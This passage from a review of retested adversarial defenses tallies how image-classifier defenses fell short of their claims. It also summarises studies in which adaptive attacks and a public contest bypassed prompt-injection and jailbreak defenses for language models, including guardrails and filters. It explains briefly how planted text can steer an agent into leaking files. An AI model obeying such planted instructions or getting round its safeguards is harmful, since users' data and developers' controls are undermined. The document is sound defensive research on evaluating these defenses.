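| Hwang et al. | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Mao et al. | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon et al. | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

All nine defenses fell short of their claims. Four were less accurate than the static model they were supposed to protect, though for three of these the loss was two points or less, which suggests only that the defense had no effect. Alfarra et al. try to make the classifier more confident in the answer it has already given. This cannot correct a wrong answer, so the static and defended models gave identical results. Croce et al. reduced the accuracy of both to 63.7% with adversarial examples transferred from the static model. Alfarra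 et al. had noted that their defense was weak against such examples.

Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on static defenses. This is true of the best static models, but the defense by Yoon et al. raised its own static model from 0% to 33.7%. The attack ran for only ten steps, which took a lot of computation because of the defense's randomness, so the true figure could be lower. Even 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves, and the defense takes 176 times the computation.

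Several of the inflated claims came from running AutoAttack on the static model and then testing the full defense on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image. The static models were already fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered, and the defense classified them well. The defense by Kang et al. had 60.9% accuracy in this test. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging perturbation found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the static model.

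The retests have weaknesses too. Croce and colleagues had to write their own version of the defense by Wu et al. because its code was not available, and they had to train their own model for Chen et al. They ran the defense by Mao et al. on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defense, although attacks from the static model gave nearly the same accuracy as in the original paper.

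### Adding the counts

Adding up every result, including the ICLR 2018 count, gives 50 tests and 46 failures. That total is wrong in several ways.

| Group | Tested | Broken | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection methods, 2017 | 10, from 7 papers | 10, from 7 papers | An informed attacker evades the detector |
| ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 | Robustness claim false under its own threat model |
| Conference papers, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Robustness below the original evaluation |
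| Black-box tests, 2021 | 9 | No count of breaks | Seven gained under 25 points on an undefended network |
| Test-time defenses, 2022 | 9 | 9 | Accuracy below the claim |

Four of the nine defenses in the black-box study also appear in the 2020 group: k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds are Odd, ensemble diversity and error-correcting codes. Removing these duplicates leaves 46 distinct methods. The failure count excludes the whole black-box study because it did not test anyone's claim. Attackers broke 39 of the remaining 41 methods. Counting papers instead of methods, with seven from the 2017 study, gives 36 of 38.

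Matching defenses by name takes some care because researchers use the abbreviation ADP for two unrelated defenses, ensemble diversity and the 2021 defense by Yoon et al. Different teams also attack the same defense separately. For example, Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack on The Odds are Odd. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study, described earlier, covered four of the thirteen defenses from 2020. AutoAttack only partly broke two of those four, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. A merged list should therefore include each defense once, with the lowest accuracy that a valid attack produced and the date of the earliest demonstrated break.

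The pooled failure rate is 36 in 38, or 95%, with a Wilson interval of 83% to 99%. That interval is far too narrow, because attackers chose most of the 38 papers for their own reasons rather than at random, and several defenses are variations on one another. The criteria for failure also differ, so a detector that forces an attacker to make changes 10% larger counts the same as a classifier whose accuracy drops from 50% to zero.

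The verdicts also come from very few people. Carlini was an author of the 2017, 2018 and 2020 studies, which account for 27 of the 36 broken papers. Croce led both the AutoAttack work and the 2022 study that supplied the other nine. The teams behind most of the defenses in the 2020 study confirmed its results, so the overlap is no reason to doubt those. But the studies are not independent samples of what attackers can do, and a mistake in one team's methods could affect many verdicts.

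In 2024 Carlini wrote that he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. Adding his total to the studies' counts would count most of them twice, because the 27 papers above already make up most of his published total. The count reaches 30 with the 2024 security-conference defense and two earlier defenses whose breaks Tramèr and colleagues cite, defensive distillation (broken with Wagner) and pixel deflection (broken with Athalye). Carlini does not list the defenses or say whether he counts papers or methods. He also does not say how many defenses he attacked without success, so his total cannot give a failure rate.

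## Counts for defenses of language models

Attackers target language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. If the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools like an email account, it might obey the planted text and send the user's private files to a stranger.

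Neither attack involves a correct label for the model to keep, so robust accuracy doesn't apply. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. If the scoring is right, the measured rate is a lower bound, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Researchers measure usefulness separately, often as the share of ordinary tasks that the defended model still completes.

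### Twelve defenses, 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report the largest count in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They chose twelve recent defenses to cover four kinds of technique, and bypassed all twelve. Most of the team is from AI companies, and two members, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the image counts.

Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to the model's input. Training defenses teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defenses run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The table gives the success rates of a weak or fixed attack and of the retest's automated attacks.

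| Defense | Technique | Weaker attack | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
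| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they mostly kept each defense's original test. The tests for RPO and Circuit Breakers measure jailbreaks, and the other ten measure prompt injections. Even the prompt injection tests differ. StruQ's 100% means the attackers always got the model to print a phrase they chose, while Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's. So PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is a better defense than Circuit Breakers.

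The figures in the "weaker attack" column are also not always the ones a defense's developers reported. For eight of the twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues measured the figure themselves with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The column gives 5% for Meta SecAlign, whose own paper reported 2% on that benchmark. Nasr and colleagues write that most of the defenses originally reported rates near zero, but only six of the twelve are below 10% in the table. The summary chart, as transcribed by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, shows 0% for Model Armor where the detailed results have 28%, and using the chart's figure would raise the count to seven. The study is therefore better evidence that weak tests mislead than of how far each defense fell short of its published claim.

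For seven of the defenses, the study also gives results for the same models without the defense. The table below covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
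| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, six of the seven defenses lowered attack success by 11 percentage points or less, so the attacks broke them almost completely. The seventh, PIGuard, lowered it by 29 points, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

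The result for GPT-5 Mini is less clear. Spotlighting cut attack success on this model from 75% to 47% without making it less useful, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. They expect an attacker with a larger budget to do much better against it. Their search made up to 800 attempts per scenario but ran only once, and they say its results vary a lot between runs, so some of the 28-point gap may be due to chance.

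The fixed attack from AgentDojo never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. Any new defense tested on that model with that attack would have received a perfect score, whether or not it did anything.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the defenses, and the participants beat every one. Participants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

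The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search was run only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two people.

The contest also shows how much an attack success rate depends on its denominator. On one MELON challenge with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it, so participants still got through. On a Spotlighting challenge with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% without the defense to 43.7% with it. Participants differed in skill and effort, so neither change measures the effect of the defense precisely. For an attacker who can easily keep trying, the share of scenarios that anyone eventually beats matters more than the success rate per attempt.

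### What twelve out of twelve leaves out

A break counts only if it respects the defense's own threat model, and it is debatable whether a few of these do. MELON depends on a check that attackers do not know about. Even without knowledge of the defense, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and with full knowledge it succeeded 95%. Against the filters, the automated attack received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The contest participants had less information and still produced 123 successful injections in the strictest setting.

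Nasr and colleagues also left out a family of defenses that would probably have done well. These defenses, including CaMeL, make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text can't change the plan, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues object that such defenses suit a limited set of tasks and make agents less useful. That may be a good reason not to deploy them, but the study's failure rate still applies only to defenses that let untrusted text influence what the model does next. Within that group, the Wilson interval for 12 of 12 is 76% to 100%, assuming the twelve are a random sample, which is doubtful.

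### Other retests

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in outside material that the agent reads. They left two defenses out of the Llama tests because of how that agent formats its input. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time in each of the fourteen remaining combinations of defense and agent.

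Without any defense, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most of the defenses lowered the rate on the Vicuna agent, one of them to 12%. One detector flagged 61% of ordinary attacks on both agents, but only 1% of adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. They did not measure how the defenses affected normal use. Their main comparison is between an ordinary attack on an undefended agent and a stronger attack on a defended one, so it can't show how much protection each defense still gave. They also did not compare their results with each defense's published claims, and several of the eight defenses are general techniques with no single claim to refute.

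Two of the eight, the Protect AI detector and prompt sandwiching, are also among the later twelve, so the two studies cover 18 distinct defenses. Each study broke every defense it tested, by its own criteria. If a break requires more than 50% attack success, however, Spotlighting and PIGuard are unbroken on GPT-5 Mini but broken on the three other models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

A separate team, Schwinn and Geisler, had also broken Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they reached 100% attack success on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack works on the model's internal numbers, not on text alone, so it needs more access to the model than the attacks in the 2025 retest did. The retest reports no confirmations from the developers of the defenses, whereas twelve of the thirteen teams in the 2020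 image study had confirmed its results. Independent breaks like this one partly make up for the missing confirmations.

Some papers retest defenses without claiming to have broken them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) puts several jailbreak defenses through a harder test than their developers used, and describes the results as "not a correction of the original papers". If developers claimed only that a defense stopped the attacks known at the time, it may do badly on a harder test without that claim being false.

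In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine configurations meant to stop a model from leaking secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Output filtering, in which ordinary program code checks each response before the user sees it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

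If those attacks were a random sample, the result would imply a leak rate below about 0.02%. But attackers do not choose at random, and another attacker may find an approach that this one did not. The nine configurations were built for the test, so they do not add to a count of published defenses.

Meta, which makes the defenses PromptGuard and Meta SecAlign, published guidance on agent security three weeks after the retest of the twelve, though not in reply to it. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models and recommends limiting what an agent can do without human supervision.

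### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

A defense can also be credited with refusals made by the model it protects. Developers often put a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests, in front of a model that already refuses many harmful requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that published safety figures attribute the combined effect of both models to the guardrail.

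An evaluator can easily count a guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. In one test with 100 harmful prompts, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the 62 prompts that were blocked or refused.

Zhang and colleagues changed only what the guardrail could read, and kept the guardrail, the two models behind it and the harmful requests the same.

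| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks, per 100 | Model refusals, per 100 | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the request arrived in a form it cannot read | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail never receives the plain request. An evaluator can create the third by accident, since benchmarks often store the plain and disguised versions side by side. Attack success was 1% in the third situation, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received what the attacker had sent.

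The same mistake inflated the apparent benefit of ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. When ECSO could read the plain request, it lowered attack success on one model by 63 points. When it could read only what the attacker sent, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant. Exposing this difference did not require a stronger attack. In the image studies, Croce and colleagues found something similar when they compared test-time defenses with the underlying static models.

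SemanticSmooth, another defense that Zhang and colleagues tested, gave nearly the same results under both procedures, so the evaluator's mistake had little effect on them. The results did vary with the type of attack. Against one type of disguise, SemanticSmooth lowered attack success from 57% to 2% on one of the models. Against another, 30% to 49% of attacks still succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other evaluation tools and one benchmark, and found conditions that make the mistake easy but no published figure that it had inflated. Their measure divides up credit for refusals, not for harm prevented. A system whose guardrail contributes nothing may still be safe because the model refuses on its own. Their work does not add to the number of breaks, but it casts doubt on how much of the claimed protection comes from the defense.

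### Comparison with the image record

As in the 2017 and 2020 image studies, attackers broke every defense they selected. Testing had arguably got worse since then. Ten of the thirteen image papers in the 2020 study included an adaptive attack, while researchers commonly test language-model defenses against only a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

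The results are harder to interpret than those for images. Without a perturbation budget to limit the attacker, the attack success rate depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. It also depends on the model, since the same defense can fail 99% of the time on one model and 47% of the time on another.

People are also better at attacking language models than image classifiers, for which simple programs find adversarial examples far more reliably than humans do. Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based methods unreliable for text. A language-model defense that survives automated attacks has therefore passed a weaker test than an image defense that survives AutoAttack.

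Scoring is another source of error. A program can check whether an agent sent an email the user didn't ask for, but the score for a jailbreak usually comes from another model. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes raised their scores without achieving the real goal, so they checked all successful attacks by hand. Such errors make a defense look worse than it is, so an unchecked attack success rate may not be a minimum. When Zhang and colleagues had three other models rescore their results, every comparison kept its direction and statistical significance, but the rates depended on the judge. Part of the difference between two papers' rates can therefore come from a change of judge.

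## Public lists of defenses and their breaks

Three public lists are a starting point for checking whether a particular defense has failed. RobustML lists authors' claims about their defenses, RobustBench lists models' results on a standard test, and Nicholas Carlini's list covers all kinds of papers on adversarial examples. None is a complete record of breaks. The newest published defenses on RobustML date from 2019, and the newest on RobustBench's main leaderboard date from 2024.

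### RobustML

RobustML is a website that lists white-box defenses with open-source code. Each row gives a defense's paper, conference, dataset, threat model, clean accuracy and claimed robustness. The last column is for security evaluations by outsiders who also released their code. Anyone can submit a defense or an analysis. Croce and colleagues wrote that people submitted analyses too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field.

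A copy from December 2025 has 17 rows from 14 papers. The analyses column is blank in every row, though the copy may have lost that column's contents. Results published elsewhere fill most of the blanks, and the table covers the ten papers with a later result.

| Defense | Claim on RobustML | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0.45% attack success | Broken |
| Pixel deflection | 81% | Broken |
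| Guided denoiser (Liao et al.) | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 86% at 10/255 | 0% at 8/255 |
| Thermometer encoding | 79% | 30% |
| Input transformations | 70% | 0% |
| SAP | 51% at 4/255 | 0.1% at 8/255 |
| PixelDefend | 70% | 9% without adversarial training |
| Adversarial training (Madry et al.) | 46% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training of inner layers (Sinha et al.) | 53.82% | 49.12% |

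The first eight defenses in the table failed badly. The other two fell short by a few points, and part of Sinha et al.'s shortfall may come from a slightly larger budget in the retest. Of the four papers missing from the table, three offer certified defenses. The fourth describes an MNIST model by Schott et al., which none of the retest studies discussed so far included. In total, the defenses in 8 of the 14 papers failed badly, or 8 of the 11 (73%) without a certificate. This is close to the 78% for ICLR 2018, but the agreement means little because five of the eight are ICLR 2018 papers.

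Some defenses were retested at a different budget from the one in the original claim. The claim for random resizing is at a budget of 10/255, and the retest reached 0% with only 8/255. Any change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the retest refutes the claim. The attackers of SAP used twice the budget listed in its row, so their result doesn't by itself refute the claimed 51%.

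RobustML lists PixelDefend's claimed robust accuracy as 70%, while Athalye and colleagues list it as 46% at the same budget. The higher figure is probably for PixelDefend combined with adversarial training, which was no more robust than adversarial training alone, at about 47%. If so, robust accuracy was about 23 points below the claim. Subtracting the 9% measured for PixelDefend without adversarial training from the 70% claim would give a fall of 61 points, which is wrong for both versions.

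### RobustBench

In April 2026, the main RobustBench leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, listed 98 defended models and one undefended model. RobustBench has other leaderboards for CIFAR-100, ImageNet, a second measure of how much an image is changed, and ordinary image damage such as fog. One paper can have several entries, and one 2021 paper has five. As of August 2025, nobody had changed the project's code since March, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

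Two columns report robust accuracy. The first gives each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, which the maintainers run themselves. The second gives the lowest figure from any evaluation, including attacks that outsiders submit. One certified model has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

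The two columns differ for 16 of the 98 models. In 11 cases the gap is 0.13 points or less, and it arises because the models' own authors had run a slightly stronger attack. The larger gaps matter more, especially when the defense is a component added to an already robust model. The table compares four such models with the ones they were built on. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

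| Added component | Dataset | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE (Kang et al.) | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to add one to two points of accuracy to each of three models. Attackers then replaced its gradient with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018, and all three models scored slightly worse than the originals. The neural ODE defense seemed to add almost five points, until attackers transferred adversarial examples from the underlying model. All these figures, including those for the original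 models, are upper bounds on robustness, so a loss of half a point isn't evidence of harm. But none of the four defended models shows any sign of a gain.

Ranking by the best-known column also changes which model comes first. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which is the AutoAttack figure for the first MeanSparse entry. That entry's best-known figure is 73.10%, below the unmodified model's 73.71%.

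AutoAttack raises a warning when it may have overestimated a model's robustness, and the leaderboard has a column for these warnings. It raised no warning for either CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse. The column reads "Unknown" for 31 of the 98 models. When the two accuracy columns agree, a reader can't tell whether outsiders tried and failed to lower the accuracy further or nobody tried.

RobustBench does not list the accuracy that authors claimed, so readers can't tell from it alone whether a claim was false. The bottom four models have robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, which is close to no robustness. A model at 45% may have met its claim or missed it by 20 points, and readers have to check the paper to know which.

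### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimization loop on each input. Croce and colleagues give practical reasons for these rules:

- Without usable gradients, an attacker has to search by querying the model, which works less well, or build a substitute gradient for the particular defense, which is hard to standardize.
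- A randomized model may label the same image differently on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Averaging over the randomness helps attackers but is sometimes not enough.
- Computing a gradient through an optimization loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that RobustBench's rules may bias its leaderboard, and say they will lift the rules if reliable standard tests appear. RobustBench exempts defenses with provable guarantees from the rules.

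These rules remove the defenses that fail most often, as the ICLR 2018 papers show. The gradient rule excludes thermometer encoding and the input transformations, the rule against random choices excludes SAP and random resizing, and the rule against optimization loops excludes Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. Since LID is a detector rather than a classifier, the rules would probably have excluded all seven broken defenses and admitted the two that held up. A leaderboard limited to that conference would have shown almost no failures, even though seven of the nine defenses were broken.

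On the actual leaderboard, 15 of the 98 models (15%) keep less than half of their clean accuracy under the best known attack, which is AutoAdvExBench's threshold for a successful attack. A model can fall below that threshold without its published claim being false, so the 15% can't be compared directly with the 95% failure rate in the pooled retest studies. But anyone who took the leaderboard as a sample of published defenses would be far too optimistic about the defenses that aren't on it.

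### Carlini's list of papers

Carlini kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, he describes the list as unfiltered and more than 1,000 papers long (Carlini, 2018). Waseda University's *New pages* reports that it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, and announces a weekly continuation. A classifier trained on the original entries now picks the papers, so some choices will be wrong.

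The list includes papers that propose defenses, break them or do neither, but it doesn't link a defense to the paper that broke it. Searching the titles for a defense's name often doesn't find that paper either. The title *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* names none of the seven defenses the paper broke, and the title of the 2020 study of thirteen defenses doesn't name any of them. The list is more useful for estimating the size of the literature than for checking whether a particular defense has been broken.

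### How to look up a defense

There are four places to look, and each can miss a break.

1. The lists. Search RobustML and RobustBench for the paper's title, and check that the dataset, budget and clean accuracy match. A defense may be missing because nobody submitted it or because it breaks RobustBench's rules, so its absence says nothing about whether it works.

2. Papers that cite the defense. Search their full text, including the tables and appendices, for the defense's name. A study of a dozen defenses may mention each one only in the body. Some breaks appear only in blog posts or talks, which citation indexes often miss. Some papers also retest a defense without trying to refute its claim, as Mahmood and colleagues did, so a low number in a citing paper isn't always a break.

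3. The code repository's issues, including closed ones. Users sometimes report there that they got a much lower accuracy than the paper did. The cause may be their own mistake. Some defenses also have no repository to check.

4. Later versions of the paper and code. Authors may lower a claim, narrow the threat model or add a component without mentioning an attack. They may also leave the paper as it was. After Carlini broke the 2024 security-conference defense, its authors changed the code, so someone who downloaded it later would not have had the version he first broke.

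Before comparing two entries, it is important to check that they describe the same model. RobustML's separate page for proposed defenses lists a claimed robust accuracy of 32.32% for a defense by Mustafa et al. that separates the classes more widely inside the network. RobustBench lists 0.28% for the same paper, on the same dataset and at the same budget. This is probably a complete break, but the clean accuracy is 90.62% on RobustML and 89.16% on RobustBench, so the two figures may come from different trained models. Checking the paper's code could settle this.

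A break needs checking as well, because a retest can contain errors, as the erratum on SAP showed.

### An example: k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All appeared at ICLR 2020. Its paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training.

RobustML doesn't list this model. On RobustBench, its robust accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under the best known attack. That attack ran Square Attack, a black-box search that is part of AutoAttack, 30 times. Both results are poor, but the leaderboard doesn't show what the paper claimed for the model.

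The same row has a note about an adaptive evaluation that left 0.16% on a different network with adversarial training. This result comes from Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study and refutes the 50.0% claim.

The 7.40% and the 0.16% don't conflict, because they belong to different networks. Comparing the 7.40% with the 50.0% would still show that the defense had failed, but would understate the fall by seven percentage points. Nothing in the code repository or later versions of the paper could make the original claim true now, but they could show whether somebody broke the defense before Tramèr and colleagues did, which neither RobustML nor RobustBench records.

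## How far claimed accuracy fell on retest

When a defense fails a retest, its accuracy can be 0.5 or 60 percentage points below the claimed figure. Readers need to know which is more common to decide how much to discount a newly published figure.

### Three measures of the fall

Let $C$ be the claimed robust accuracy, $R$ the retested robust accuracy and $B$ the baseline, which is the robust accuracy of the model that the defense is supposed to improve. The simplest measure is the fall in percentage points:

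$$\text{fall} = C - R.$$

The share of the claimed gain that disappears compares the fall with what the defense was supposed to add:

$$\text{share of gain lost} = \frac{C - R}{C - B}.$$

The share of the claimed accuracy gain lost on retest is 0% when the claim holds exactly, 100% when the defended model only matches the baseline, and above 100% when it does worse than the baseline. The change in rank is the number of places a defense moves when retested figures replace the claimed ones for a whole group of defenses.

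Which of two defenses did worse can depend on the measure, as it does for two of the test-time defenses from the 2022 retest. The ranks below are among eight defenses, because the ninth used a smaller budget.

| Defense | Claimed | Retested | Baseline (static model) | Fall | Share of gain lost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu et al. | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 4.7 points | 174% | 3rd to 2nd |
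| Yoon et al. | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.0 points | 52% | 2nd to 6th |

The defense by Yoon et al. fell by far more points than the defense by Wu et al. and ranked far lower. But it started from a model with no robustness and kept about half of the gain it claimed, while the defense by Wu et al. added nothing to a model that was already robust. The fall in points is the better measure for judging how robust a system will be, and the share of the gain lost is better for deciding whether a component is worth using.

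The share of a defense's gain lost on retest can mislead if the baseline's accuracy was also overstated. Carmon et al., who add unlabelled images to adversarial training, claimed 62.5% on CIFAR-10, but their defense scored 59.53% on retest. Madry et al. claimed 47.04% for ordinary adversarial training, so the 2.97-point drop is 19% of the claimed gain. But the retest also lowered the baseline, to 44.04%. The lead was 15.46 points before the retest and 15.49 points after, so none of the gain was lost. It is safer to compare the lead between the two claimed figures with the lead between the two retested ones.

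### Which figure is the claim

A paper often reports several accuracies for one defense, so the size of the fall depends on which one counts as the claim. RobustML lists 86% for the random resizing and padding defense by Xie and colleagues, but the strongest attack in the defense's own paper reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The 2018 retest reduced it to 0%, a fall of either 86 or 32.8 points.

Careful retests of the same defense can start from different claimed accuracies. For the Max-Mahalanobis loss, Croce and Hein used 31.4%, while Tramèr and colleagues used 24%. Both retests reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the fall was about 31 percentage points in the first and 24 in the second.

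Both the 86% and the 32.8% are percentages of the images that the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier has 75% clean accuracy, 86% of its correctly classified images is 64.5% of all images.

The most defensible baseline for measuring the fall is the lowest accuracy a paper reports under its stated threat model. If a paper reports both 86% and 32.8% under the same threat model, its own results already refute the higher figure. This baseline gives smaller falls, though, and readers often see only the figure in the abstract. Measuring from that figure is better for readers who want to know how far to discount an abstract. Either baseline is reasonable if a study uses it consistently, but falls measured from different baselines are not comparable.

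### How AutoAttack works

Drops in accuracy are easier to compare across defenses when every model faces the same attack. Projected gradient descent, the usual choice, works well only if the user picks a good step size and a good loss function. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, so that users don't have to make those choices.

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual error measure. This is projected gradient descent that sets its own step size over 100 steps. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget, to search widely. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the error, or if progress has stopped.

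2. Auto-PGD with a different error measure, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy can lose its gradient when a classifier's scores are very large, and DLR is there to deal with that problem.

3. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary. Instead of increasing the error within the budget, it looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It can work on some models whose gradients mislead the other attacks.

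4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, for up to 5,000 queries. It can succeed where a defense has made the gradient useless.

If $z_y$ is the score for the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the DLR measure is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

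If the three highest scores are 10, 7 and 4, and the 10 belongs to the correct label, DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is also −0.5, so a defense can't mask its gradient from this attack by rescaling its scores. DLR is positive when the model gets the label wrong.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which aims at one wrong label at a time and tries the nine that the model scores highest. This can lower accuracy much further, as on a model by Kim and Wang, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one.

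The table gives the accuracy that each attack, and all four together, left on three CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry et al.) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

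On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy for the Max-Mahalanobis model, which has none. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did best. Across the study's 49 deterministic models, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

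### The 2020 retest

In the introduction to their 2020 study of models from 35 papers, Croce and Hein report that two models met their claimed accuracy under AutoAttack, and one did under AutoAttack+, a version that takes slightly more computation. Their detailed results show only one such model, by Qin et al., with a claimed accuracy of 52.81% and a retested accuracy of 52.84%. Qin et al. had attacked it using projected gradient descent from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

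For the 49 models without randomness, the median fall was 3.9 points, and the middle half of the falls were between 2.5 and 11.5 points.

| Change on retest | Models |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.03 points | 1 |
| Fell by less than 5 points | 27 |
| Fell by 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Fell by 10 to 20 points | 2 |
| Fell by 20 to 30 points | 3 |
| Fell by 30 to 40 points | 7 |
| Fell by more than 40 points | 1 |

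Measured in points, the falls form two groups. Accuracy changed by less than 10 points for 36 models, with a median change of 2.9. The other 13 fell by a median of 31.4 points, and only two of them fell by less than 20. The mean for all 49 is 10.6 points, which is a poor guide to any single defense because most fell by much less and the rest usually by much more.

These are the 13 large falls. All are for CIFAR-10 except the first, which is for MNIST.

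| Defense | Claimed | Retested | Fall in points | Share of claim lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernelized manifold mapping (Taghanaki et al.) | 64.25% | 0.00% | 64.25 | 100% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 | 60% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 | 65% |
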